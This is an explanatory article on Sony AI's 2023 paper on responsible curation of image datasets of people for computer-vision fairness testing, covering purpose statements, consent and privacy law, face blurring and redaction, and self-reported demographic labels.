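# "Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation": Sony AI's 2023 recommendations for collecting images of people

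## The problem the paper addresses, and why purpose comes first

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that analyzes images and video. Much of it deals with people, for example by finding faces in a photograph, spotting pedestrians in front of a car, or estimating the position of an athlete's limbs. Researchers call this human-centric computer vision (HCCV). Developers train such a system on one collection of images and then measure how well it works on another, called an evaluation dataset.

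*Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) sets out what the makers of an evaluation dataset should settle before they collect any pictures of people. All six authors worked at Sony AI. Their recommendations cover purpose, consent and privacy, and diversity. They apply to tests of fairness (whether a system works equally well for different groups of people) and robustness (whether it still works when the camera, lighting or setting changes). They are not meant for testing systems that predict race, gender, sexual orientation or disability from a picture.

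### Scraped pictures and missing labels

HCCV researchers have mostly gathered images by web scraping, in which a program downloads photographs from the internet without anyone asking the people in them. This is cheap and can yield millions of images. Andrews and colleagues link scraping to two problems. Creators have had to withdraw datasets over privacy, and the images lack the information needed to test for fairness.

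MS-Celeb-1M is a well-documented example of a withdrawn dataset. Microsoft Research published it in 2016 to help researchers develop face recognition. It held about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. Most of them were actors, but *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) reports that they also included 798 journalists, along with academics, artists and activists. Some were public critics of face recognition. Microsoft also distributed 900,000 more names without pictures, so that other researchers could collect the images themselves.

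Microsoft took the dataset's website down without an announcement in April 2019, after Harvey's investigation and critical reporting by the Financial Times. When journalists asked, it said the site had gone "because the research challenge is over", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) still count this as a retraction in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, because it came within days of the second of two critical reports. The withdrawal changed rather little for the people pictured. Peng and colleagues found that copies remained on file-sharing sites. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cite the dataset or its offshoots, they also found 54 uses in papers from 2020.

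The second, less visible failure is that scraped photographs seldom come with the information needed to check for bias. To find out whether a face detector misses older women with dark skin more often than other people, a developer needs the age, gender and skin colour of the person in each picture. When these aren't recorded, somebody has to guess them.

Racial Faces in the Wild, a dataset for measuring racial bias in face recognition, takes its images from MS-Celeb-1M and sorts people into four groups of 3,000 using race scores from Face++, a service owned by the Chinese company Megvii. Although it was intended to expose bias, the dataset has both failures, since the people in it never agreed to take part and software assigned their race.

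### How the authors worked

The paper first appeared online on 7 February 2023, under another title. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took a second version, *Principlism Guided Responsible Data Curation*, to a workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The final version appeared that December in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, another leading conference, which selected it for an oral presentation.

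The team included engineers, lawyers, and people with backgrounds in philosophy and social science. They began by discussing principles of research ethics, drafted a list of concerns, and revised it against the literature. They searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar by theme, picked papers by title and abstract, and followed their citations. Including government documents and news reports, the review covered 500 studies and online resources. The review was selective and relied on the team's own experience, so another team might have chosen differently.

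The authors first sorted the material into seven categories: purpose, acquisition, consent, privacy, ownership, diversity and maintenance. They combined consent and privacy because the same laws govern both, and added ownership to that category. They spread acquisition, which includes recruiting and paying contributors, across the remaining categories. They left out maintenance because it mostly concerns what happens after a dataset is created.

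The ethical framework behind the advice is principlism, which grew out of guidelines for protecting people who take part in research. It consists of four principles:

- Autonomy is respect for people's right to decide for themselves. The authors' example is informed consent from those who appear in a dataset.
- Beneficence is the duty to do good. For a dataset creator, it means assessing the benefits of a dataset during its design, including benefits to society at large.
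- Non-maleficence is the duty to avoid harm, and it requires the same assessment of possible harms.
- Justice is the fair sharing of risks, costs and benefits. It guides decisions about what to pay contributors, who gets access to the data, and whom the dataset should represent.

Principlism does not rank these duties, and they can conflict. For example, justice may require more pictures of a small minority whose members are also the easiest to identify. Alice Xiang, who leads Sony's work on AI ethics and co-wrote the paper, says in Sony AI's *Navigating Responsible Data Curation Takes the Spotlight at NeurIPS 2023* (2024) that ethical aims sometimes conflict and that perfectly ethical data collection will never exist.

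Universities already have committees that apply principles of this kind. In the United States these are Institutional Review Boards, which examine research on human beings before it starts. But scraped photographs often never go through such a review, because many HCCV researchers do not regard their work as research on human subjects and the usual rules treat publicly available data as low risk. Andrews and colleagues object that data that look harmless separately can reveal private facts when combined. The rules also focus on the study itself, with little about what others may later do with the data.

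Review boards do oversee some datasets. In 2019, a creator of DukeMTMC, a dataset of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, apologised for violating the review board's guidelines. Peng and colleagues conclude that such boards are an imperfect fit for this research and that the field should not rely on them to regulate datasets.

Most other remedies come after the data has been collected. The best-known documentation scheme, Datasheets for Datasets, has more than fifty questions about a dataset's motivation, contents and uses, which creators commonly answer afterwards. Conferences ask authors to reflect on social consequences after they have finished the research. Auditors examine datasets that are already in circulation. These measures can reveal a problem, but they can't be used to get consent from a stranger whose face a program downloaded years ago, or to find out how old that person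 was. Guidelines for the planning stage existed before 2023, but Andrews and colleagues find them too general or poorly justified. They give the example of the People + AI Guidebook, which recommends writing a specification for a dataset but does not explain why.

To make their advice usable, the authors turned it into a checklist, printed as an appendix, for teams to discuss before collection begins. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, so that a team has to describe, for example, how it will get outsiders to check its stated purpose. Many questions still begin with "Can you", however, which invites a yes or no. Teams may change or skip items that do not fit their project, and the authors warn that working through the list does not guarantee ethical compliance. A team does not fail the checklist by giving poor answers, and an outsider cannot use it alone to tell a careful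 project from a careless one.

### What a dataset is for

Purpose comes first because the other decisions depend on it. A team cannot choose its labels until it knows what the test will measure. It also cannot ask people for informed consent without telling them what they would be consenting to. Many machine learning researchers skip defining a purpose and value general-purpose datasets instead.

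The consequences show up in fairness research. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to June 2021 and documented the 226 datasets in them. Andrews and colleagues report that 28 of these were computer vision datasets, and that only eight of the 28 were created with fairness in mind. Seven of the eight consisted of scraped images of people, and five of those seven were for analysing faces. Andrews and colleagues call datasets created with fairness in mind "fairness-aware" and the others "fairness-unaware".

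COCO, a widely used collection of images of everyday scenes, is fairness-unaware. Its creators wanted to help computers recognise objects in context and recorded nothing about who the people in the scenes were. Researchers who want to test for bias with COCO therefore pay annotators to label people's traits by eye. This limits the test to traits that annotators think they can see and brings their own biases into the labels. A wrong guess about someone's gender or race can also hurt that person.

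Fairness-aware datasets have the opposite weakness. They have group labels, which are also guesses, but mostly lack labels for the task. A developer cannot use labelled faces to check software that estimates body posture or outlines each person in a street scene. Hospitals, carmakers and sports analysts have uses for such software.

Andrews and colleagues use the term "dirty data" for data with missing or incorrect information, distorted by individual and societal biases. They count inferred labels as dirty. Such labels can distort a fairness test. Suppose a detector misses 20% of people with darker skin and 10% of people with lighter skin, and the two groups are equally large. If annotators put one person in five into the wrong group at random, the group labelled "darker" will include some lighter-skinned people, and its measured miss rate will fall to 18%. The rate for the "lighter" group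 will rise to 12%, so the measured gap will be 6 percentage points instead of 10. If the annotators err mostly on dark or blurred pictures, where the detector also struggles, the measured gap could move in either direction.

"Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" therefore advises against repurposing existing datasets for fairness tests. It recommends that creators build new ones and record facts about the people, the camera and the surroundings from the start.

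### Purpose statements

Dataset creators should write a purpose statement before they collect any data. It records why they want the data, what the dataset should contain, which uses they will permit and who the users will be. Andrews and colleagues expect the statement to prevent purpose creep, where data comes to be used in ways that people did not agree to, and hindsight bias, where creators tend to describe a dataset's purpose to fit the data they already have.

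A statement for an imagined set of pedestrian pictures might read like this:

> We are collecting these photographs to find out whether pedestrian detectors miss people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin, and whether night or distance widens the gap. We want full-body pictures of adults on streets in at least five countries, taken by day and by night, from the height of a car's front camera and 5 to 50 metres away. We want at least 1,000 people in each of three skin-colour groups. People will report their own age and skin colour, and we will record the camera, distance and lighting. Carmakers, researchers and safety regulators may use the pictures to test detectors and may publish the results. Nobody may use them to train a model, to identify or follow a person, or to guess anyone's race or gender. For any other use, we will ask the people in the pictures first.

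Most of these sentences settle something that would be hard to change later, such as the number of people. Suppose a detector misses about 10% of pedestrians. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 4 percentage points, so a real gap of 5 points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the same gap would be easy to detect. The permitted uses can go straight into the consent form. A reader can also notice, while there is still time to change the plan, that it covers adults only, so the test won't measure how well the detector finds children, who are smaller and may be easier to miss.

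"Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" acknowledges that datasheets include many of the same questions, so the recommendation is new mainly in its timing. The case for that timing is based on an argument about human habits rather than an experiment. The argument is plausible, though a team could still write a vague purpose statement in advance or quietly revise it afterwards.

Outside review is meant to guard against that. In a registered report, researchers submit a study's plan to a journal, which provisionally accepts it before they collect any data. More than 300 journals offer this format, which is supposed to keep disappointing results from going unpublished. Peng and colleagues tentatively proposed that conferences review plans for datasets in a similar way. Andrews and colleagues take up the proposal partly because collecting pictures with consent is expensive, and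 a team would take less financial risk if it knew in advance that a conference would publish the dataset.

The fit is not exact. With datasets, a disappearing result is less of a danger than the team ending up with something other than what it planned, perhaps because too few people in one group volunteered. Reviewers would have to do a second round of work to compare the finished dataset with the plan.

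A harder problem is that a purpose statement binds a dataset's creators much more than its later users. The MS-Celeb-1M website restricted the dataset to non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories offering models trained on it, and only three repeated the restriction.

Purposes also shift because technology improves. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset from 2007, tests whether software can tell that two photographs show the same person. The best reported accuracy was 84.5% in 2010, too low for most products, and it later reached 99.9%. Commercial systems produced only 3 of the 38 results on the dataset's website from before 2014, but 41 of the 49 from after 2016. A warning against using the dataset to vouch for commercial products appeared only in 2019. The creators could hardly have planned for all this in 2007, which is why Peng and colleagues want dataset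 creators to monitor a dataset and update its terms for as long as people use it. Andrews and colleagues set maintenance aside, and so left out much of what would keep a dataset's use in line with its stated purpose.

A good purpose also does not make up for bad sourcing. IBM created Diversity in Faces in 2019 to counter the dominance of light-skinned men in earlier datasets, using about a million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) pointed out that the people pictured had not consented. IBM defended the project as an effort to make face recognition fairer and said that only verified researchers had access. Plaintiffs then sued IBM and several other companies under Illinois law. According to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*, the suits were dismissed, some by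 agreement and the rest mainly because the events had too little connection with Illinois.

### What to test on in the meantime

The advice against repurposing datasets has a drawback. Someone who follows it while building posture-estimation software for physiotherapists may find no suitable dataset. The software is then likely to go unchecked for bias, and any bias it has would harm patients.

In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang calls the same dilemma a "catch-22", because developers who wanted to make a model more ethical by measuring its bias had to use problematically sourced datasets, which undermined their aim. Her answer was to build the missing dataset, and Sony AI released its own consent-based benchmark, FHIBE, in November 2025. In 2023, however, most developers had neither that dataset nor the money to make one. In remarks to Sony AI in 2024, Xiang asked for incremental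 improvement on a very low baseline, which is easier to follow than the paper's flat recommendation.

The recommendation rests on two objections, which support different conclusions. The first is that the labels are unreliable. In the pedestrian arithmetic above, bad labels shrank the measured gap but didn't hide it. A developer who finds a large gap with an old dataset therefore has good reason to investigate, while one who finds no gap has learned little. This makes the objection much stronger against using such a dataset to certify a system as fair than against using it to look for problems.

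The other objection is that the people in the pictures never agreed to this, and better labels would not fix that. How serious the objection is depends on what the developer does with the pictures. Using a dataset the developer already has for an internal check probably adds little to the wrong done to the people in it, and may protect many others. Publishing a new benchmark made from the same images is harder to defend, because it spreads their faces further and can attach new guesses about who they are, as Racial Faces in the Wild did.

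## Consent and privacy: what people in the images are owed

Informed consent is a long-standing rule of research on human beings. It requires that people know enough about a study to decide whether to join it (information), understand what the researchers told them (comprehension), and agree without being forced or unduly influenced (voluntariness). Andrews and colleagues want dataset creators to meet all three conditions. Refusing consent may be a person's last defence against a harmful use of their picture. Creators who never ask are also less likely to learn what harm their dataset could do.

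### How consent goes wrong

FFHQ is a collection of face photographs that its creators scraped from the web. People who find themselves in it can ask to be removed, but most have no way of knowing that they are in it. Andrews and colleagues call this opt-out hollow and point out that it leaves people to track their own faces across datasets that often only approved researchers can open.

The pattern has continued since the criticism. *REALEDIT* (2025), a dataset of edited pictures from Reddit, lets people remove their photograph by deleting it from Reddit or filling in a form. The dataset stores links instead of image files, so a picture deleted from Reddit is automatically removed from the dataset too. This is an improvement, but only the person who posted a picture can delete it, and they may not be the person in it.

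Voluntariness is harder to judge. Andrews and colleagues cite a 2019 Atlantic article about allegations that Google had used homeless people to train its Pixel phone. Recruiters had approached homeless people of colour to try to correct racial bias. Someone in desperate need may accept money on terms that are against their interests. Paying a poor person is not coercive in itself, since someone who refuses is no worse off. The problem arises when recruiters seek people out because poverty makes it hard for them to refuse. Excluding homeless people would avoid this, but then nobody could test whether the system works for them.

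The third case is a 2019 study of software that tells Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. The researchers had obtained consent, but critics objected that the technology could help the Chinese state watch Uyghurs, whose human rights it was already violating. Andrews and colleagues question how well the participants were informed. Someone can understand every sentence of a form about facial features without realizing what a working classifier would make possible. Even perfect understanding would not have resolved the critics' objection, because most of the people at risk were Uyghurs who took no part in the study, and the participants could not consent for them.

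People misjudge ordinary pictures too. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor*, asked online workers to imagine they were the subject of sample photographs and rate how comfortable they would be sharing them. The workers then rated how much sharing that kind of information would violate their privacy. They were more comfortable sharing family photographs and pictures of cars with visible number plates than their privacy ratings implied. A consent form that only mentions "photographs" may therefore lead people to underestimate what they are giving away.

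### Why a Creative Commons licence is not consent

Some dataset creators have relied on Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse a work without asking its owner each time. Andrews and colleagues call this a loophole. Their argument against it has four premises:

1. A Creative Commons licence gives up some of the rights of the copyright owner, who is usually the photographer.
2. Copyright protects the photograph as a creative work. It does not cover the face of the person in it.
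3. Privacy and data protection laws give that person separate rights over the use of their face.
4. The photographer cannot give up those rights on the person's behalf.

The licence therefore does not supply the consent of the person pictured. If a wedding guest posts a photograph of the bride on Flickr under an open licence, the bride has not agreed to anything. Even someone who licenses a self-portrait has agreed only to let others copy it, probably without thinking of face recognition.

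The rights in the third premise extend further in some places than in others, so the argument does not prove that the law always requires the bride's consent.

### What the laws cover

Andrews and colleagues overstate the European position. They write that under Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has separate EU and UK versions, images containing faces are biometric data and require consent. But Article 4(11) only defines consent. Article 4(14) defines biometric data more narrowly, as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" and that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. PANELFIT's *Biometric data* gives the example of extracting facial features from a picture to measure them.

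Recital 51, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, states that photographs count as biometric data only when processed by a technical means that allows unique identification (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 51 UK GDPR*). An official Irish reply published by the Oireachtas (2018), Ireland's parliament, applied this to the photograph on a government services card and concluded that collecting and printing a simple image did not involve specially protected data. In the AI Now Institute's *Regulating Biometrics* (2023), the legal scholar Els Kindt also reads the definition as excluding raw face images, whether stored in a database or posted on a website.

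Biometric data also fall under the strictest rules, those for "special category" data, only when someone uses them to uniquely identify a person, according to *Key data protection concepts*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. The judges in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, a British case, noted that the drafters had apparently added this condition to narrow the category. Even then, explicit consent is only one of several grounds for using the data, as the IAPP's *Biometrics in the EU* explains.

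A folder of scraped holiday pictures is therefore probably not biometric data, while a face recognition benchmark that includes measurements of each face may well be. The holiday pictures are still personal data if someone could identify the people in them, because Article 4(1) of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person. A dataset creator needs a lawful basis for using such data, and a copyright licence isn't one. This weaker argument still counts against the loophole, but consent is not always mandatory. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that it is not the only legal basis.

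The European rules may change. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification of data protection law. The member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and streamline the rules for training AI, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They have yet to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

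For US law, Andrews and colleagues rely on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, which they say requires consent even for publicly available images. The act does require consent once software scans the geometry of a face, whether or not the scan could identify anyone. But its definition of a biometric identifier expressly excludes photographs, so downloading a picture does not by itself require consent. A 2024 amendment limited the damages people can claim for repeated scans but kept that exclusion.

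Andrews and colleagues cite China's Personal Information Protection Law. Article 28 classes biometric data as sensitive, and Article 29 requires individual consent for processing sensitive data. As in Europe, applying these rules to scraped pictures depends on whether an ordinary photograph counts as biometric data.

### Asking people, and letting them change their minds

The ethical advice is stricter than these laws. Andrews and colleagues recommend explicit consent from everyone who appears in a dataset or whom someone could otherwise identify from it. It should cover the sharing of their facial, body and biometric information for fairness and robustness tests. The forms should use plain language, because few people know much about AI. For the imagined pedestrian dataset, part of a form might read like this:

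> We will use your photographs to check whether the systems that help cars notice pedestrians work as well for you as for other people. Companies and universities in other countries will see your face and body. They are not allowed to use the pictures to find out who you are. You can say no, and you can change your mind later by phone, post or online. We will then delete your pictures and ask everyone who has a copy to do the same, but we cannot be certain they will.

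Children, and adults whose illness or disability seriously limits their ability to protect themselves, need a guardian's consent to be included. Andrews and colleagues think that relying on this consent alone would disregard the person's own views and dignity. Following UNICEF's procedures for collecting data, they recommend also using suitable language and tools to seek the person's assent, meaning their own informed agreement. If a nine-year-old does not want to be in the dataset, the team takes no pictures of the child, even if both parents have signed. The recommendation is less helpful for babies, who cannot understand the request. The team must either include their pictures with only the guardian's consent or leave them out.

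Vulnerability also depends on circumstances. Andrews and colleagues borrow a framework from the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission and treat vulnerability as a matter of degree. A healthy, well-educated employee may find it hard to refuse when a manager asks for a photograph. The remedy would be for someone outside the chain of command to ask instead. Other people may need extra educational material, assurances about payment, or a say in designing the project.

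Consent also includes the right to withdraw it. Andrews and colleagues describe two ways to give people continuing control:

- With dynamic consent, people use an online platform to manage their permissions. They can agree to everything, decide case by case, or opt in to particular kinds of use. Medical researchers have already used this approach.
- A steering board or charitable trust, made up of representative participants, can decide how others may use the data. This spares people a stream of requests, but a board can approve a use that some participants dislike, so they still need a way to leave.

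Both may be impractical, depending on the dataset's size. The minimum is a simple way to withdraw, with an alternative for people who lack internet access or are uncomfortable with computers.

Letting people withdraw creates problems that Andrews and colleagues do not explore. To find someone's pictures, the team must keep a record linking each person to their images, which is itself a privacy risk. Withdrawals can also make test results less reliable. Losing 30 of 1,000 people in a group will hardly change the results, but losing 30 of 60 increases the standard error for that group by about 40%, and scores from before and after the withdrawals are no longer strictly comparable.

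Creators should also record each person's country of residence, so that they know which laws apply and whom a change in the law affects. The GDPR, for example, gave people an explicit right to withdraw consent at any time, which its predecessor had not. A team without these records would not have known who had gained this right.

### Why blurring a face may not be enough

A photograph taken in a street usually includes people who never signed a consent form. The common solution is to blur their faces. Andrews and colleagues doubt that blurring makes people anonymous, and cite an experiment with Flickr photographs.

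*Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that tries to identify a person from the head, body and surrounding scene. After receiving about ten labelled pictures of each person, the system had to recognise the same people in other pictures. It also compared people within an album, so that an easily recognised picture could help with a difficult one. In the easier test, the system had to choose among 581 people, and the new pictures came largely from the same events as the labelled ones. In the harder test, it had to choose among 199 people, and the new pictures came from different days, often with the people in different clothes. The table gives the share of correct answers when the heads in all the pictures, including the labelled ones, had the same treatment.

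| Heads in the pictures | Same event | Different days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| Blurred | 79.2% | 36.0% |
| Blacked out | 71.3% | 23.9% |
| Always guessing the most common person | 0.78% | 1.97% |

Blurring every head made little difference when people wore the same clothes in the same place. It helped more on different days, but the system was still right about 18 times as often as the simple guess.

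The system had a fixed list of candidates and labelled pictures of each of them. A stranger may have neither, so these figures do not mean that a stranger could name 79% of the blurred people in a street photograph. The threat is more realistic from someone who already has a person's photographs, such as a colleague or a social media company. The figures may also understate the threat, because Oh and colleagues used 2016 image recognition software and only the pictures themselves, without dates or locations.

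A blurred face can also leak information. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) showed how to approximately reverse Gaussian blur, the most common kind, as standard software applies it. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which spreads out the details of a face without destroying them. The attack searches for an image that would give the same result when blurred. It assumes that the attacker knows the exact blurring method and settings, which some dataset creators publish. Replacing the face with sufficiently coarse blocks of colour resists the attack, and covering it with a black box leaves nothing of the face to recover. Neither hides clues outside the face, such as a footballer's shirt number, and the study did not examine such clues.

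### What to remove instead

Many things in a picture besides a face can identify someone. Andrews and colleagues refer to a list of 68 privacy attributes, including tattoos, signatures and contact details, which they attribute to the Visual Redactions dataset, but the list comes from its parent dataset, VISPR, published by Orekondy and colleagues in 2017. Orekondy's team drew up 104 candidate attributes from European and American privacy law, the rules of social networks, and pictures that people had shared, then cut and merged them. One of the 68 is "safe", for pictures with none of the others. Visual Redactions itself has 24 attributes, which annotators outlined by hand.

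Andrews and colleagues suggest removing the entire body, clothing and accessories of anyone who has not consented, along with any revealing text except the copyright owner's details. They also want teams to test whether the result is anonymous. Their standard comes from the European Data Protection Board, which requires protection against singling a person out, linking records about them, and inferring facts about them.

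*Connecting Pixels to Privacy and Utility* (2018) partly supports this. Orekondy, Fritz and Schiele blacked out the outlined regions and asked online workers whether they could still see the private item. The redaction succeeded for 94% of the images. Some of the failures came from clues elsewhere in the picture, such as the shadow of a wheelchair. But when the region filled more than half the picture, removing it left nothing useful. The study also tested only whether a particular item was visible, and hiding an item is easier than preventing someone from working out who a person is.

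In an evaluation dataset, whole-body redaction makes the test less realistic, because a pedestrian detector has to work on streets full of black silhouettes. The dataset's creators must also decide whether detecting a silhouette counts as a success. Other methods may affect the test less. *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (2025) compares eleven methods, including blurring the whole person and replacing them with an avatar.

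Andrews and colleagues want human annotators to draw the regions or check those that software proposes, for two reasons. First, pedestrian detectors have been more precise for people with lighter skin, and a similar fault in redaction software would leave people with darker skin exposed more often. Second, redaction software that finds a face by locating its eyes, nose and mouth may itself perform the kind of scan that BIPA restricts. Andrews and colleagues therefore advise drawing the regions by hand when the automatic method would need biometric identifiers from people who have not consented and live in places such as Illinois, California, Washington and Texas.

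Marking private details by hand is slow. Five annotators spent about 800 hours on the 8,473 pictures in Visual Redactions, or nearly six minutes per picture, even though they had only 24 kinds of region to mark and no picture showed more than five people. At that rate, a million pictures would take more than 94,000 hours. The annotators also have to look at the private details they are hiding.

Software can now attempt much of this work. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that prompts an AI model to look for names, number plates, visible disabilities and whole bodies, among other things. In the test on Visual Redactions, the system prompts the model for at most five regions, which would be too few for a crowded street. Such systems strengthen the case for having software propose regions and people check them, at least where the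 law allows it.

Image files also contain hidden data about when and where pictures were taken and with what camera, and Flickr keeps this data by default. Andrews and colleagues recommend replacing exact coordinates with a city and country, and deleting personal details that users have added unless copyright law protects them. They advise against deleting all the hidden data, because testers need the camera settings to find out whether a system fails with certain lenses or in poor light.

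### Uses that nobody foresaw

All of this assumes the people in the pictures can know what they are agreeing to. That is hard to know when a dataset may circulate for decades, because technology can change as much as it did after Labeled Faces in the Wild came out.

Andrews and colleagues partly accept the objection. They say that consent reduces but does not eliminate the risk of a dataset losing images later, because people may still withdraw if they discover a privacy problem they had not known about. They recommend making consent ongoing. The purpose statement limits what people agree to at the start, and dynamic consent or a board lets them consider new uses as they arise.

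A person's later refusal to have their picture used is effective as long as users return to the dataset's owner for permission. The owner of a medical database can enforce a refusal if researchers can consult the data only through the owner. This isn't possible when anyone can download the dataset, as the surviving copies of MS-Celeb-1M illustrate. Creators could keep the pictures on their own servers and test other people's models there, which would make later refusals much more effective. But outsiders would then find it harder to inspect the pictures and find mistakes in the test.

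## Diversity: how to describe people, and how to treat those who label them

Once people have agreed to appear in a dataset, its creators have to decide what to record about them. A fairness test compares groups, so its result depends on which groups the creators choose and who sorts people into them. In most existing datasets, annotators sort people by eye, but Andrews and colleagues want people to describe themselves.

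### Why guessed labels go wrong

Dataset creators often use sex and gender interchangeably. This ignores transgender people and intersex people, whose physical sex characteristics do not fit the usual definitions of male and female. Andrews and colleagues also state that sex is itself a social construct, citing a 1988 essay by the philosopher Judith Butler. Many biologists would disagree, because they define sex by whether a body is organised to produce eggs or sperm. The paper's recommendations do not depend on this claim, because accepting that sex and gender can differ is enough reason not to record one as the other.

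Creators also mix up race and ethnicity. National censuses offer no common standard, because some countries ask about nationality and others about colour, language, religion or tribe, and governments change the categories over time.

FairFace is a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. Its creators based their racial categories on those of the US Census Bureau and treated them as labels for people's "physical race". The bureau says its categories follow a social definition of race, not a biological or genetic one, so Andrews and colleagues find it contradictory to infer such a category from someone's face. They are right to object to the word "physical", but people do sort one another by appearance, and a dataset could sensibly record how strangers see someone. The label would then depend on who the strangers were. FairFace's creators did not disclose their annotators'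 demographics, and an annotator in Brazil, where people often think of race as a continuum of colour, might not sort faces as an American would.

When annotators disagree about someone's race, the creators of FairFace and several other datasets discard the picture. This is especially likely to remove pictures of people of mixed ancestry. The remaining pictures mostly show people who match the annotators' idea of their group, so testing a model on these pictures cannot reveal a fault that mainly affects everyone else.

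Age is also hard to judge from a picture. In OpenImages MIAP, a set of labels for people in web photographs, annotators could not place 40.2% of the people in an age group. Some of these people were probably too small or blurred for anyone to judge, but annotators also misjudge age in clear pictures. Make-up and facial expressions change how old someone looks, and annotators are less accurate with people outside their own demographic group.

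### What to ask people instead

Andrews and colleagues recommend collecting the following from the people in the pictures:

- Their exact age in years when the picture was taken. Testers can then group ages as they like, whereas a dataset that only records "20 to 39" is hard to compare with one that uses "18 to 29".
- Their pronouns, such as "she", "he" or "they", if they are willing to give them.
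- Their ancestry, in place of race. People say where their ancestors, such as their great-grandparents, came from, and choose from the United Nations' list of world regions, which includes Eastern Africa and Southern Asia.
- Phenotypic attributes, which are visible physical traits such as skin colour, eye colour, hair type, height and weight.
- Features that people choose, such as hairstyle, make-up, clothing and accessories. These can reveal whether a model relies on stereotypes.
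- Disability and pregnancy, if people volunteer them. The creators should publish only totals, to protect people's safety. For disability, the authors point to the American Community Survey, which asks about difficulties with hearing, vision, thinking, walking, self-care and living independently.

People should be able to choose several identities, and to write their own answer when none of the options fits. "Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" advises against labelling that option "other", because the word marks some people as outside the norm. Open questions give more accurate answers but take longer to fill in and are harder to analyse, so the paper suggests combining them with fixed options. Someone still has to group the written answers before a tester can compare error rates, which means that outsiders still do some of the sorting.

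Creators should also ask these questions for each picture, since a person's identity may change between pictures. This is tedious for someone who contributes twenty pictures from the same afternoon, but a form that carries over the previous answers and lets the person edit them would remove most of the work.

The case for asking about ancestry is weaker than the case for asking for exact age. "Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" describes ancestry as more stable and less confusing than race or ethnicity, citing a 2001 article by Peter Aspinall on ethnicity data in health research. But answers about region of origin can miss the difference a tester is looking for. A Black American and a white American whose great-grandparents were all born in Ohio could both truthfully answer "Northern America". The form would have to specify how far back to go, and many people don't know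 where their earlier ancestors came from.

Asking for pronouns has a similar limit in an international dataset. Finnish and Turkish have no separate words for "he" and "she", so the question makes little sense in those languages unless the form explains it. A tester who wants to compare men with women may do better to ask about gender directly, again with the option not to answer.

### A record for one photograph

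Suppose a woman contributes a picture to the imagined pedestrian dataset. A record that follows most of this advice might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a tester could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 67 | Whether the detector misses older people more often |
| Pronouns | She | Whether it works equally well for people who use "she", "he" or "they" |
| Ancestry | Southern Asia and Eastern Africa | Whether it works worse for people from certain regions, or of mixed ancestry |
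| Skin colour | Dark brown | Whether it misses people with darker skin more often |
| Height and weight | 152 cm, 58 kg | Whether it misses short or slight people |
| Clothing and accessories | Long black coat, headscarf, walking stick | Whether dark or loose clothing hides people from it |
| Time and light | November, 6.40 pm, street lamps | Whether it fails after dark |
| Weather | Light rain | Whether rain reduces its accuracy |
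| Place | Pedestrian crossing, Leeds, UK | Whether it fails in certain cities or kinds of street |
| Camera | Model, lens, 1.3 m high, 35 m away, no flash | Whether failures come from the equipment or the distance |

The camera stores some of this automatically. The woman can report the rest, or the team can estimate it, for instance by looking up the weather for that hour.

The last four rows matter for fairness because without them a tester can easily blame the wrong cause for a gap between groups. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, whatever their skin colour. If a fifth of the pictures of lighter-skinned people and three-fifths of those of darker-skinned people were taken at night, the detector will miss 8% of the first group and 14% of the second, entirely because of the lighting. A tester who knows when each picture was taken can compare the groups separately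 by day and by night, and will find no gap.

Each characteristic added to such a comparison reduces the number of people who fit it. The pedestrian dataset was to have about 3,000 people. If half of them are women, a fifth of those are over 60, a third of those have darker skin, half of those appear at night, and a fifth of those stand more than 30 metres away, only ten people are left. Detailed records let a tester make precise comparisons, but the results are reliable only if the dataset is large.

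The record leaves out disability, as "Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" recommends. This protects the woman, but it also prevents an outside tester from finding out whether the detector misses disabled people. A published total of 90 people with walking difficulties shows that the dataset includes them, but not how well the detector works for them. The creators could keep the individual answers private, run the test themselves and publish only the error rate. Keeping disability private is hard in practice, because the accessories field lists the woman's walking stick and so reveals some of what the team agreed to withhold.

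### Whether self-description measures the right thing

People know their own age and family history, so it is better to ask them than to have an annotator guess. Asking also avoids the insult of a wrong guess. Under laws such as the GDPR, people can ask to see the data that an organisation holds about them, which may include what its staff inferred, so a team that guesses someone's race may have to show them that guess.

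However, nobody can check most of these answers from the image. People may understate their weight, or claim to belong to a group that the recruiters are paying to find. Even honest answers may not be comparable. Two people with the same skin colour might describe it differently because one lives among lighter-skinned people and the other among darker-skinned people.

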